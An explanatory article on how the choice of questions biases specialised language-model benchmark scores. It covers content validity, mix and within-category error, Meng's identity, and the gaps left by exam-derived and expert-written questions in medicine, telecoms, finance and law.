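# Selection bias and representativeness in specialised benchmarks for language models

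## What is a specialised benchmark a sample of?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure the performance of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Each question, or item, has an entry in an answer key. For a multiple-choice question, the entry is the correct option. For an open question, it is usually a rubric, a set of criteria that a human grader or a second model applies to the answer. The score is most often the percentage of questions the model gets right. Here, "question" also covers a long conversation with a patient or a piece of office work, if it receives one mark.

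*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen et al., 2025) sorts 283 benchmarks into three groups, which test general capabilities such as reasoning, particular domains such as law or physics, and particular concerns such as safety. A specialised benchmark is one that tests a domain. It may hold a few hundred or a few thousand questions, but people read the result as a statement about the whole field and say, for example, that a model that does well on a medical benchmark "knows medicine".

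MedQA, a widely used medical benchmark, takes its questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Each question describes a patient in a paragraph and then asks, for example, for the diagnosis. A legal benchmark can similarly reuse questions from the bar exam, such as a paragraph about a disputed lease with four possible rulings. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that the bar exam checks the baseline knowledge a person needs before entering practice. In telecommunications, *TeleQnA* (Maatouk, Ayed and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,000 multiple-choice questions on standards and research, including one that asks what the abbreviation EIRP stands for (Equivalent Isotropic Radiated Power). *OTel* (2026), an open collection of telecoms data and models, lists TeleQnA among the field's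 current benchmarks.

No benchmark can include every question that comes up in medicine or telecoms. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes a benchmark's questions as "a sample from a much larger conceptual set". If the chosen questions differ from that larger set in a way that raises or lowers the score, the score has selection bias.

### From the field to the score

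A specialised benchmark involves a target domain, a sampling frame, a set of chosen questions and a score. The target domain is everything a reader takes the score to be about, such as all the questions that telecoms engineers need answered at work. The sampling frame is the pool from which the builders drew the questions. For TeleQnA, this was about 25,000 pages of open-access standards and research material, or some six million words. The score is calculated from a model's answers to the chosen questions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored 74.9% on TeleQnA in 2023.

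Polls have this same chain, and survey researchers have worked with it for decades. A pollster who surveys a country's adults by ringing numbers from a directory, for example, never reaches people without a listed number. Survey researchers have a name for each loss in their standard framework, total survey error. As *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) summarises it, coverage, sampling and nonresponse concern who ends up in the survey, while validity, measurement error and processing concern what happens to their answers. Most of this framework also applies to benchmarks.

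A sampling frame can leave out whole kinds of work from the target domain. Open standards and research papers do not include the manual for a particular piece of network equipment, or the log of a fault on a live network. To fill that gap, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), all at the equipment maker ZTE, built *TeleCom-Bench*, a set of 22,678 questions. They added product manuals and turned the records of real network repairs into tasks. The eight models they tested scored above 90% at recognising what an engineer's request was about, but only around 30% at drafting a solution. The work missing from the older frame therefore includes some very easy parts and some very hard ones, so nobody can guess from a TeleQnA score how a model would do on it. The two figures do not measure the error in a TeleQnA score, because both come from the newly added material.

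Benchmark builders also drop material when they choose questions from the frame, often for good reasons. Maatouk and colleagues had one copy of GPT-3.5 write questions from a passage and a second copy answer them with the passage in view. If the second copy picked a different option from the one marked correct, they discarded the question. A filter then removed questions that referred to a figure, and a telecoms expert reviewed the rest, dropping those that were wrong or of purely local interest. These steps remove bad questions, but the automatic check also discards any sound question whose source passage GPT-3.5 misread, and there is no reason to think those questions are typical of the rest. Xiao and colleagues kept a repair record only if the fix measurably improved the live network. This makes their answer key unusually trustworthy but excludes faults that resisted repair.

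Grading, the last step, adds its own error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) measured the sources of variation in results on 141 questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The panel of three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variation, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this error. Consistent grading cannot correct for a badly chosen set of questions, and the paper treats whether a benchmark covers its subject as a separate question that requires outside data.

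*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the set, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for generalised accuracy because it has to allow for chance in which questions were included. In NIST's data on 22 models, some pairs of models differed reliably on the benchmark's own questions but not across the wider universe. That universe still contains only similar questions, so results from a telecoms benchmark with no equipment manuals generalise, at best, to other telecoms questions without equipment manuals. The larger margin of error accounts for chance in drawing questions from the sampling frame, but not for what the frame left out.

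### Content validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes four ways of showing that a test measures what its makers claim. Two compare test scores with an outside result, either at the same time or later. The third, content validity, requires showing that the items are "a sample of a universe in which the investigator is interested". The tester defines the universe and samples from it systematically, so the case for the test depends on how it was constructed. That case holds only for people who accept the universe as the definition of the thing being measured. Where no such universe exists, as with anxiety or intelligence, the tester needs the fourth kind, construct validity, which requires evidence that the scores behave as a theory of the trait predicts.

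A benchmark has low content validity if it covers only a narrow part of its subject. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "poetry" benchmark that may never test for haikus. Alaa and colleagues give an example from psychiatry. In 1982, a researcher compared the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire that measures the severity of depression, with the nine official criteria for depression at the time. The questionnaire covered six criteria well and two (sleep and eating) in part, but left out agitation.

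Alaa and colleagues argue that medicine is well suited to the same exercise because it already has long, structured lists of diseases, symptoms, drugs and procedures, and hospital records show how often each one comes up. They tried it on MedQA, using software to extract medical concepts from the exam questions and from doctors' notes at a large academic medical centre, with the same vocabulary for both. They also sorted every question and note into one of 15 clinical situations, such as making a diagnosis or managing a treatment. MedQA covered a range of these situations but focused heavily on diagnosis and had too little on treatment. The notes also contained far more concepts per case than the exam questions did, and many of those concepts were irrelevant to the decision.

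One weakness of the comparison is that it uses progress notes, which doctors write about patients already under their care and which probably lean towards treatment. MedQA might have looked less lopsided against other hospital records, such as those from first visits to the emergency department, since choosing the records for comparison also means choosing the target domain.

Alaa and colleagues also tested whether models that answered a MedQA question correctly got matching patient cases right. They matched each exam question with ten cases that turned on the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 scored 71% on MedQA and 28% on the patient cases. Among cases matched to questions it had answered correctly, it scored only 29%. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, fell from 54% to 48%. Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct exam answer does little to predict performance on the real case, which fits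 GPT-4 better than some of the others. For a medical model called Orpomed, accuracy rose from 24% on all cases to 38% on those whose exam question it had answered correctly. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the real notes, and the exam offers answer options while real cases do not. These models are now old, so the percentages matter less than the method.

Freiesleben (2026), a philosopher of science, argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that a well-drawn sample is not enough to establish construct validity. Machine-learning researchers already accept that test questions should be representative, unseen by the model and sufficiently numerous. In Cronbach and Meehl's scheme, this is only one part of content validity. The builder also has to justify the choice of tasks, their format and the rule for marking errors, which requires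 a theory of the ability. Freiesleben wants the builder to set out this theory before writing a test, as a nomological network, a map of how the ability relates to concrete tasks and to other abilities. The builder then makes a benchmark for each task on the map and checks whether scores across many models correlate as the map predicts. For example, reasoning scores should rise with working-memory scores and have no link with emotional intelligence. When a prediction fails, either the benchmark or the map has to change. Freiesleben concedes that there is no clear way to tell which, and that a map drawn from human psychology may not fit language models.

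How far this applies to a specialised benchmark depends on the claim someone makes with it. The claim "This model correctly answers 80% of the questions that doctors on these wards ask" is about a set of questions that one could in principle list, so good sampling provides most of the support it needs. Freiesleben's demand seems right for a claim like "This model can reason like a doctor", which refers to no such set. Much of the confusion around medical scores comes from using evidence for the first kind of claim to support the second.

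### Coverage, representativeness and the target mix

Even with an agreed universe, "representative" can mean several things. In 1979, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller counted six uses of the phrase "representative sample", one of which was merely an unsupported assertion about the data. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) found that recent papers on AI datasets still make this unsupported assertion. They also found two serious meanings that are in tension. One is a miniature, in which every group has the same share of the sample as it has of the population. The other is coverage, which they nickname Noah's Ark, in which every relevant group is included, in whatever numbers.

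Coverage means that each part of the domain has enough questions to measure it at all. Representativeness means that the questions are typical of their parts of the domain and that each part has the right share of the total. These shares make up the target mix, which is commonly set in one of three ways. A frequency mix gives each category the share it has in real use; Alaa and colleagues lean this way when they judge a concept's relevance by how common it is in patient records. A mix by stakes gives more room to categories where a wrong answer does more harm. An equal mix gives every category the same share. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, describe a version of the equal mix for datasets about people, in which every subgroup of users is equally represented, even if that means oversampling the small ones.

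A benchmark can represent one of these mixes very well and another poorly. In an invented example, 70% of calls to a clinic's medical advice line concern minor ailments, 27% concern chronic illness and 3% are emergencies. The benchmark's builders write 300 questions in exactly those proportions. The stakes column below assumes that the clinic's safety officer wants half the weight on emergencies.

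| Category | Questions in the benchmark (matches frequency) | Questions needed by stakes | Questions needed for equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor ailments | 210 | 60 | 100 |
| Chronic illness | 81 | 90 | 100 |
| Emergencies | 9 | 150 | 100 |

This benchmark has the ideal mix of questions for estimating how often callers get a correct answer, but it is nearly useless to the safety officer. A model could fail all nine emergency questions and still score 97%. With so few emergency questions, a single wrong answer also moves the emergency result by 11 percentage points. The equal mix avoids that problem, but it depends on how someone defines the categories. Splitting chronic illness into diabetes and asthma would raise their combined share of the benchmark from a third to a half.

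The right mix of questions depends on what the reader wants to know, so statistics cannot settle it. In TeleQnA, 65% of the questions come from research publications and research overviews, 20% from detailed standards specifications, 10% from overviews of standards and 5% from vocabulary. Even the smallest category has 500 questions, so the benchmark covers its own sampling frame very well. The shares of each category might suit a university laboratory, but they look wrong for a network operator whose engineers spend their days checking specifications. The mix affects the overall score, because GPT-4 got 86.8% of the vocabulary questions right and only 64.8% of those on specifications.

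Contamination and saturation are easy to confuse with selection bias. Contamination means that a model was trained on the benchmark's questions. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that this can inflate the model's score through memory alone. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI bodies, defines saturation as scores no longer separating the strongest models from one another. A benchmark can have either problem, or neither, regardless of how well its questions represent their field.

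## How can the choice of questions make a score wrong?

Selection bias has two parts, which can be separated with algebra. Suppose the target domain is divided into categories, such as chronic, preventive and acute care in medicine. For each category, let *p* be its share of the target domain and *q* its share of the benchmark. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, the percentage it would get right if it answered every question in the category. Let *b* be its expected accuracy on the kind of questions the benchmark's builders chose for that category.

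The true score is the sum of *p* × *a* over all the categories. The benchmark score, leaving chance aside, is the sum of *q* × *b*. Halfway between them lies the sum of *q* × *a*, the score on a benchmark with the wrong shares but typical questions. Going from the true score to this halfway point, and from there to the benchmark score, gives the total error (Σ means "add up over the categories"):

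expected score − true score = Σ(*q* − *p*)*a* + Σ*q*(*b* − *a*)

The mix error, Σ(*q* − *p*)*a*, comes from giving categories the wrong shares. The within-category error, Σ*q*(*b* − *a*), comes from choosing atypical questions inside a category.

Mix error can occur only if a benchmark has the wrong share of questions in some categories and the model does better in some categories than in others. A model that gets 80% in every category will score 80% whatever the shares are. The error can be no larger than the fraction of questions that would have to be replaced with questions from other categories to correct the shares, multiplied by the gap between the model's scores in its best and worst categories.

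Within-category error can arise even when each category has the right share of questions. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from AIME papers could have the right shares of algebra and geometry and still overstate how well a model handles the awkward numbers in ordinary problems.

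Demographers have split differences this way since 1955, when the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa introduced the method. One town may have a higher death rate than another because more of its people are old, or because people of the same age die more often there. Economists later developed a related technique, and *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the two coincide only in special cases. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) gives a general formula for the difference between two averages. The error formula above is that formula, with the benchmark and the target domain as the two populations.

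### A worked example

In this invented example, a hospital group wants a model to answer questions across three kinds of care. The group's target mix follows how often each kind comes up, but the benchmark consists mostly of acute cases. The questions within each kind are typical, so *b* equals *a* and all the error is mix error.

| | Target mix | Benchmark mix | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
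| Chronic care | 45% | 10% | 60% | 75% |
| Preventive care | 25% | 10% | 70% | 75% |
| Acute care | 30% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| **Score with the benchmark mix** | | | **85.0%** | **79.0%** |
| **Score with the target mix** | | | **71.5%** | **76.5%** |

Model A scores six points higher than model B on the benchmark but five points lower on the hospital group's own mix of questions. Model A's mix error is (0.10 − 0.45) × 60 for chronic care, plus (0.10 − 0.25) × 70 for preventive care, plus (0.80 − 0.30) × 90 for acute care, which comes to −21.0 − 10.5 + 45.0, or 13.5 points. The same sum for model B is 2.5 points, because B scores almost equally well in all three categories. Half of the benchmark's questions would have to change category to match the hospital group's mix, so a model's mix error can be at most half the gap between its best and worst category scores, or 15 points for A and 2.5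 for B.

Suppose the acute questions are also untypical: they describe textbook cases, and model A gets 95% of them right instead of 90%. Acute care makes up 80% of the benchmark, so this within-category error adds 0.80 × 5, or 4 points, and raises A's score to 89.0%. The same 5-point error among the chronic questions would add only half a point. Reweighting, which recomputes the score from the category results with the target mix as weights, would lower A's score from 89.0% to 73.0%, still 1.5 points too high.

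The two errors can also cancel out. If the builders had picked unusually hard acute cases, and model A got 73% of them right, its benchmark score would be 71.4%, almost exactly the true figure. Comparing the two figures would reveal no problem, even though the benchmark had far too many acute care questions and all of them were untypical. The agreement would be specific to model A, since another model might score as well on these cases as on typical ones.

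### Sampling noise

Besides selection bias, any score contains sampling noise, which comes from chance in which questions ended up in the set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller of the AI company Anthropic, describes the standard way to measure this noise, which treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. If each answer is either right or wrong, a score *s* on *n* questions has a standard error (the typical size of the noise) of √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). About 95% of the time, the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the super-population average.

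Increasing the skewed set from 500 to 10,000 questions reduces the standard error of model A's 85.0% from about 1.6 points to 0.36, and narrows the 95% interval from 81.9–88.1% to 84.3–85.7%. The true score of 71.5% is outside both intervals, and the error stays at 13.5 points. A random set of 500 questions from the target domain would be far more accurate than the skewed set of 10,000, with a standard error of about 2 points and no bias.

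Extra questions also make the wrong ranking look more certain. Model A's six-point lead over model B is about 2.5 standard errors with 500 questions, which most researchers would already accept as a real difference, and about 11 with 10,000 questions.

The formula is correct for a super-population in which 80% of questions concern acute care, but the hospital group cares about a different super-population. Miller assumes that questions are drawn at random, which is rarely true of real benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* found that 17.1% of the benchmarks it reviewed used random or stratified sampling (stratified sampling draws a set number of questions from each category), while 27.0% used convenience sampling, which takes questions because they are easy to obtain.

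Sampling noise is still worth measuring, and researchers can easily underestimate it when questions come in groups, as they often do. For example, a test may ask several questions about one passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was 1.34 points after allowing for the groups and 0.44 points without. A medical benchmark with several questions about each patient has the same problem.

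When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the standard error of the per-question differences in their scores. This usually reduces the noise, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a benchmark needs about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Many published comparisons fall short of such standards. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, re-analysed one public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks would reduce that problem, but not the skew in the hospital example.

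### Meng's identity

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, worked out exactly how the size and the quality of a sample combine. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, started from a question that officials had put to him: is a small random survey more trustworthy than a huge set of records that nobody sampled at random? The answer takes the form of an identity, an equation that is always true:

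sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

For a benchmark, the population is all *N* questions in the target domain. The benchmark contains *n* of them, a fraction *f* = *n*/*N*. For each question in the population, *R* is 1 if the question is in the benchmark and 0 if not, and *G* is 1 if the model would answer it correctly and 0 if not.

The symbol ρ is the correlation between *R* and *G* across the whole domain, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. It is positive if the benchmark tends to include questions the model gets right, and negative if it tends to include those the model gets wrong. The square root is zero if the benchmark contains the whole domain, and it grows as *f* shrinks. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of *G*, which measures how much the model's results vary from question to question. If the model got every question right, σ would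 be zero and any selection would give the correct score.

The proof starts from the benchmark score, which is the average of *R* × *G* over the domain divided by *f*, the average of *R*. Subtracting the true score, the average of *G*, leaves the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*. This covariance is ρ times the standard deviations of *R* and *G*, which are √(*f*(1 − *f*)) and σ, and dividing by *f* gives the identity. The identity holds however the builders picked the questions. It covers mix error, within-category error and chance error from sampling in a single number, because each appears as a correlation between a question being chosen and being answered correctly.

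A small correlation can cause a large error. Suppose the target domain in the hospital example contains a million questions and the benchmark contains 10,000 of them, so *f* is 0.01 and √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is 9.95. For model A, σ is 0.45. An error of 13.5 points then requires a correlation of only 0.03, which would count as no relationship in most research. In a random sample, the correlation would typically be about 0.001 in either direction.

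Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly drawn questions that would give an equally large error on average. For model A, the 10,000 skewed questions are equivalent to about 11 random ones. A skewed set of 500 would also be equivalent to about 11, because nearly all the error is bias. For model B, the same 10,000 questions are equivalent to about 280 random ones. The quality of a benchmark therefore depends partly on which model is being tested, consistent with Meng's point that data can be very good for one purpose and useless for another.

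Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. He roughly estimates that the polls of the final weeks together reached about 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. A large academic survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. If half of all voters supported Trump, this would mean that 0.95% of his supporters answered the polls, against 1.05% of everyone else. With that difference, 2.3 million answers are no more accurate than a random sample of 400. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, meaning that when a sample is biased, more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

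Meng shows that, for a fixed correlation, the error grows with the size of the population when measured in standard errors of a random sample. This is the "law of large populations", but a larger domain need not increase a benchmark's error, because the correlation can shrink. If the hospital group's domain contained ten million questions instead of one million, the same 10,000 benchmark questions would still overstate model A's score by 13.5 points, because the shares and the accuracies would be unchanged. The correlation would fall to about 0.009. The identity therefore accounts exactly for a known error, but using it to predict an error requires knowing how the correlation changes.

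Nobody can calculate the correlation from the benchmark alone, because every question in it has *R* = 1, so it contains no information about how the chosen questions differ from the others. The calculation also requires the true value from another source. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with health authorities' counts of doses. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overstated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. Its effective sample size in April was below 10. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by 4.2 points in May, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

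The third survey in that study, run by the US Census Bureau with about 75,000 responses per wave, appears to show within-category error. The Bureau weighted the answers to match the adult population on education, race, age and sex, but its estimate of vaccination was still 14 points too high. Weighting by education does not correct the estimate if, among both graduates and non-graduates, vaccinated people are more likely to reply.

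*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) shows that a larger sample of language model responses does not correct for biased selection. The paper uses PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people rated every response they received from a model, so the true average rating was known. Kawano, Li and Parker drew samples in which responses that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others. With 5% of the responses sampled, the correlation between a response's rating and its selection had a magnitude of 0.029. As the samples grew, the bias remained, and the 95% intervals contained the true average less often. Having an AI judge predict the ratings of the unsampled responses does not remove the bias, because the correction for the judge's mistakes comes from the same skewed sample.

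The identity does not cover every kind of error. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that the framework leaves out sources of survey error other than sampling. Meng also assumes that the recorded values are correct. A wrong entry in a benchmark's answer key changes the score even if the choice of questions stays the same, so anyone who calculated ρ from the total error would attribute a marking mistake to the selection of questions.

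### When the ranking survives

Many readers only want to know which model is better, and they can still learn this from a biased benchmark. The gap between two models' scores equals their true gap plus the difference between their errors. In the hospital example, A's true score is 5.0 points below B's, but the benchmark overstates A's score by 13.5 points and B's by 2.5. The difference of 11.0 points gives A a misleading lead of 6.0.

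If the error is the same for both models, the gap between them is unaffected. A model C that scored exactly ten points below A in every category would score 75.0% on the benchmark and 61.5% on the target mix. The benchmark would overstate its score by 13.5 points, as it does A's, so the gap would stay at ten. If one model is better in every category, and the questions within each category are typical, it stays ahead whatever the categories' shares, though the size of the gap can change.

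The mix of questions can determine which model scores higher overall when each model is better at some types of question. Model A is 10 points better than B at acute care, but 15 points worse at chronic care and 5 points worse at preventive care. If chronic and preventive care keep their relative sizes, A scores higher overall whenever acute care makes up more than about 53% of the questions. A hospital with a large emergency department might have a similar mix of cases, and the benchmark would then rank the two models correctly for that hospital.

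A hard benchmark is not necessarily unfair. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found that chemistry was particularly hard for the models it tested. Adding more chemistry would lower scores in general, but it would reverse the order of two models only if the higher-scoring one lost more points than the other, and the difference exceeded the original gap between them. Models with close scores are therefore the most likely to switch places. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) found reversals in 31–47% of pairs within one point of each other on four benchmarks, while the overall rankings stayed stable.

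The size of a bias is a poor guide to how much it distorts a ranking. In March 2021, the Facebook survey overstated vaccination rates in the US states by an average of 16 percentage points, and its ranking of the states agreed only weakly with the official one, with a rank correlation of 0.31 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Bradley and colleagues found that by May the overstatement was at least as large, but the rank correlation had risen to 0.78.

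Two recent papers offer ways to judge whether a benchmark's choice of questions could reverse the order of two models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) places every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and measures how far, on average, the benchmark's questions would have to move along it to match the target mix. Multiplying that distance by the fastest rate at which the gap between the two models changes with difficulty gives the maximum distortion of the gap. For example, if the questions would have to move by 0.10 on average and the gap changes by at most 30 points per unit of difficulty, the distortion is at most 3 points, so a true gap of more than 3 points cannot be reversed.

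Sun and colleagues measured how far the difficulty of questions in 25 popular benchmarks was from an even spread, and found distances of 0.10 or more in 10 of them. They argue that an even spread is the neutral choice when nobody knows the right mix. But a hospital's questions are unlikely to be spread evenly, so these distances do not measure how wrong the benchmarks are for any particular use. The method also treats two equally difficult questions as interchangeable, even if one concerns chronic care and the other acute care.

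The other approach suits benchmarks that leave out part of the domain entirely. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) writes the true gap between two models as (1 − *W*) times their gap on the kind of question the benchmark kept, plus *W* times their gap on the kind it excluded, where *W* is the excluded share. The order reverses only if the leader's advantage is smaller on the excluded questions than on the kept ones by more than the benchmark gap divided by *W*. If a model leads by six points on a benchmark that excludes 60% of its domain, this threshold is ten points, so the model would have to trail by more than four points on the excluded questions.

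Calculating the threshold requires knowing how many questions were excluded, but it doesn't require answers to them. Li could establish the excluded share for seven of ten widely used benchmarks in fields such as search and recommendation. Only a test on the excluded questions can show whether the gap shifts by that much. Li suggests having experts label a sample of them, using the threshold to determine how large a shift the sample has to rule out.

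## Where do the questions come from, and what does each source leave out?

Benchmark builders take most of their questions from licensing exams, older benchmarks, published cases and documents, logs of what people have asked a working system, or experts who write new questions. Some also use a language model to write questions. Every source leaves some questions out. Builders exclude some themselves, such as those without a checkable answer. Examiners and journal editors left out other material years earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI.

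The best figures on how benchmark builders choose questions come from *Measuring what Matters*. Its reviewers started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, left 522. Then 29 experts read those, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each. In a sample of 46 articles that two people reviewed, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate. The review also misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those in specialist journals, and only about a quarter of the benchmarks it covers test a specific application.

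Most builders combine several sources. Of the 445 benchmarks, 43.3% included newly handwritten questions, 42.6% reused an existing benchmark, 38.2% used human exams or other existing material, and 31.2% used questions generated by language models. The recommendations later in the paper describe the same 38.2% as benchmarks that reuse data from "previous benchmarks or human exams", so it is unclear exactly what that category contains. The reviewers also recorded how builders selected questions from their sources:

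| Sampling method | How the builder chooses questions | Used at all | Used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Maps out the range of tasks and picks questions within it deliberately | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | Takes every question that meets a stated rule | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random | Maps out the range of tasks and draws questions by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |
| Convenience | Takes questions that are easy to obtain | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |

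The convenience row has two totals because the paper reports convenience sampling inconsistently. According to its results, 12.3% of benchmarks relied on convenience sampling alone and "another 27.0%" used it as part of their strategy, for a total of 39.3%. Its recommendations give only the 27.0% figure.

The paper uses AIME to illustrate the risk of convenience sampling. AIME problems are meant to be solved without a calculator, so they avoid the larger numbers that language models are known to struggle with.

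### Licensing exams

A licensing exam saves a benchmark builder most of the work, because examiners have already written the questions and settled the answers, and a computer can mark multiple-choice papers instantly. The exam also follows a syllabus, which seems to define the field.

Benchmarks built from exams usually include only the parts a computer can mark. China's national medical licensing exam has a written test and a clinical skills assessment that simulates diagnosing and treating patients. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023) draws on 96,161 past questions, of which 68,119 remained after deduplication and other processing. Every question has five answer options, so the benchmark represents the written test and leaves out the clinical skills assessment.

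Finance has a similar gap. Investment professionals take the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams in three levels. In the mock exams used in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025), half of the Level III questions required a written answer. *FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,198 questions that follow the CFA and Financial Risk Manager (FRM) exams. All of them are multiple-choice, so the set leaves out the written half of Level III. Level III questions make up only 6% of the set, while Level I questions make up 47%.

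Copyright and licences also limit which questions a benchmark can use. Lin and colleagues excluded official questions from the two bodies that run the exams, and used preparation material available for academic research. They published the 5,110 questions labelled as mock or practice exams and kept the other 5,088 for a private leaderboard. FRM questions make up 15% of the public half and 35% of the private half, so developers who test a model on the public questions use a different mix from the leaderboard's.

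Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, list three exam-preparation websites as the source of MedQA's American questions, so these did not come straight from the licensing body either. They describe MedQA as a mixture of real and mock exam questions. To comply with fair use, an exception in American copyright law, they deleted one wrong option from each American question, leaving four, so random guessing would score 25% on average instead of 20%.

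In law, copyright can limit researchers to old questions. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, built Bar Exam QA from multiple-choice questions for the American bar exam. The examiners had released 1,195 of these, and the other 1,815 came from a commercial preparation book published in 2013. Other researchers can obtain the released questions, but Zheng and colleagues keep the commercial ones, which are in a more modern style, private because of copyright. *EvidenceRL* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test legal reasoning, dates the historical exams to between 1972 and 1998, so the questions available to outsiders are at least 28 years old. These questions also appear in training material distributed with MMLU, a popular general benchmark, so models may have seen them.

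Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that bar exam questions describe short, stylised, fictional events, which may not resemble the situations lawyers deal with. The exam also covers only some areas of law. *EvidenceRL* lists six: constitutional law, contracts, criminal law, evidence, real property and torts. A model could do well on all six without being tested on tax or immigration law.

Questions taken from exam papers can lose the material they refer to. Finance exams often ask several questions about one case description, table or chart. In FinExam-10K, 2,573 questions lack information needed to answer them because this shared material was lost when the questions were separated. Lin and colleagues flagged these questions and report a separate score that excludes them. They also classed 1,437 questions as hard because most of a panel of 17 models got them wrong. Of these, 1,065 are among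 the flagged questions, so much of the apparent difficulty may come from missing information rather than from the finance.

A complete exam question contains all the information needed to answer it. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) contrasts this with hospital work, where clinicians start with incomplete information and have to gather the rest step by step. A benchmark of complete exam questions cannot test whether a model would notice that a key test result is missing and ask for it.

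### Older benchmarks

Reusing an older benchmark is even easier than reusing an exam, because someone has already put the questions into a standard format. But the new benchmark inherits the old one's filters. A benchmark that reuses MedQA questions, for example, is still affected by which preparation websites they came from and which answer options were deleted.

Benchmarks that reuse questions from older ones also inherit their faults. For *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that draws on older benchmarks, a practising physician reviewed samples from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and CareQA. Many questions were malformed or ambiguous, or relied on missing images, summaries or units. One MedMCQA question consists of the words "HIV can" and a list of options, including "RNA virus", that do not complete the sentence. The review was qualitative, so it can't reliably show how common these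 faults are.

Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, write that repeated work on a dataset can improve it, but that reuse also narrows the range of tasks across benchmarks and makes contamination more likely. In their review, 7.7% of benchmarks took all their tasks from another benchmark. A field can therefore have many benchmarks drawn from few sampling frames. If two medical benchmarks contain the same exam questions, high scores on both are not independent evidence that a model knows medicine.

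### Questions written by experts

Experts can write questions about anything they know, including work that no exam covers. New questions are also less likely to be in a model's training data. The main limits are whom the builders recruit, what instructions they give and whether the answers can be checked.

The experts behind *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) came from banks, hedge funds and start-ups, and had at least two to three years' experience at large investment banks such as Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan. They helped to draw up a list of nine kinds of task, based on how complex each is and how often it comes up in investment banking. They then wrote 537 questions, and a different expert checked each one. This gives good grounds for claims about investment research. But finance also includes the work of insurance actuaries, tax advisers and loan officers at local banks, who would have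 listed other tasks.

The instructions narrowed the set further by requiring the experts to write questions that need several financial documents. This excludes quick look-ups in a single company report, even if analysts do them often. Builders commonly make such choices to keep a benchmark challenging, and some also discard questions that current models already answer correctly.

*AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy, is a much smaller example. One general practitioner wrote all 142 questions from official sources such as the national immunisation handbook and the government's lists of subsidised services and medicines. Each question briefly describes a clinical situation and has a single answer that readers can check in the source.

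| Subject | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Billing for subsidised services | 52 | 37% |
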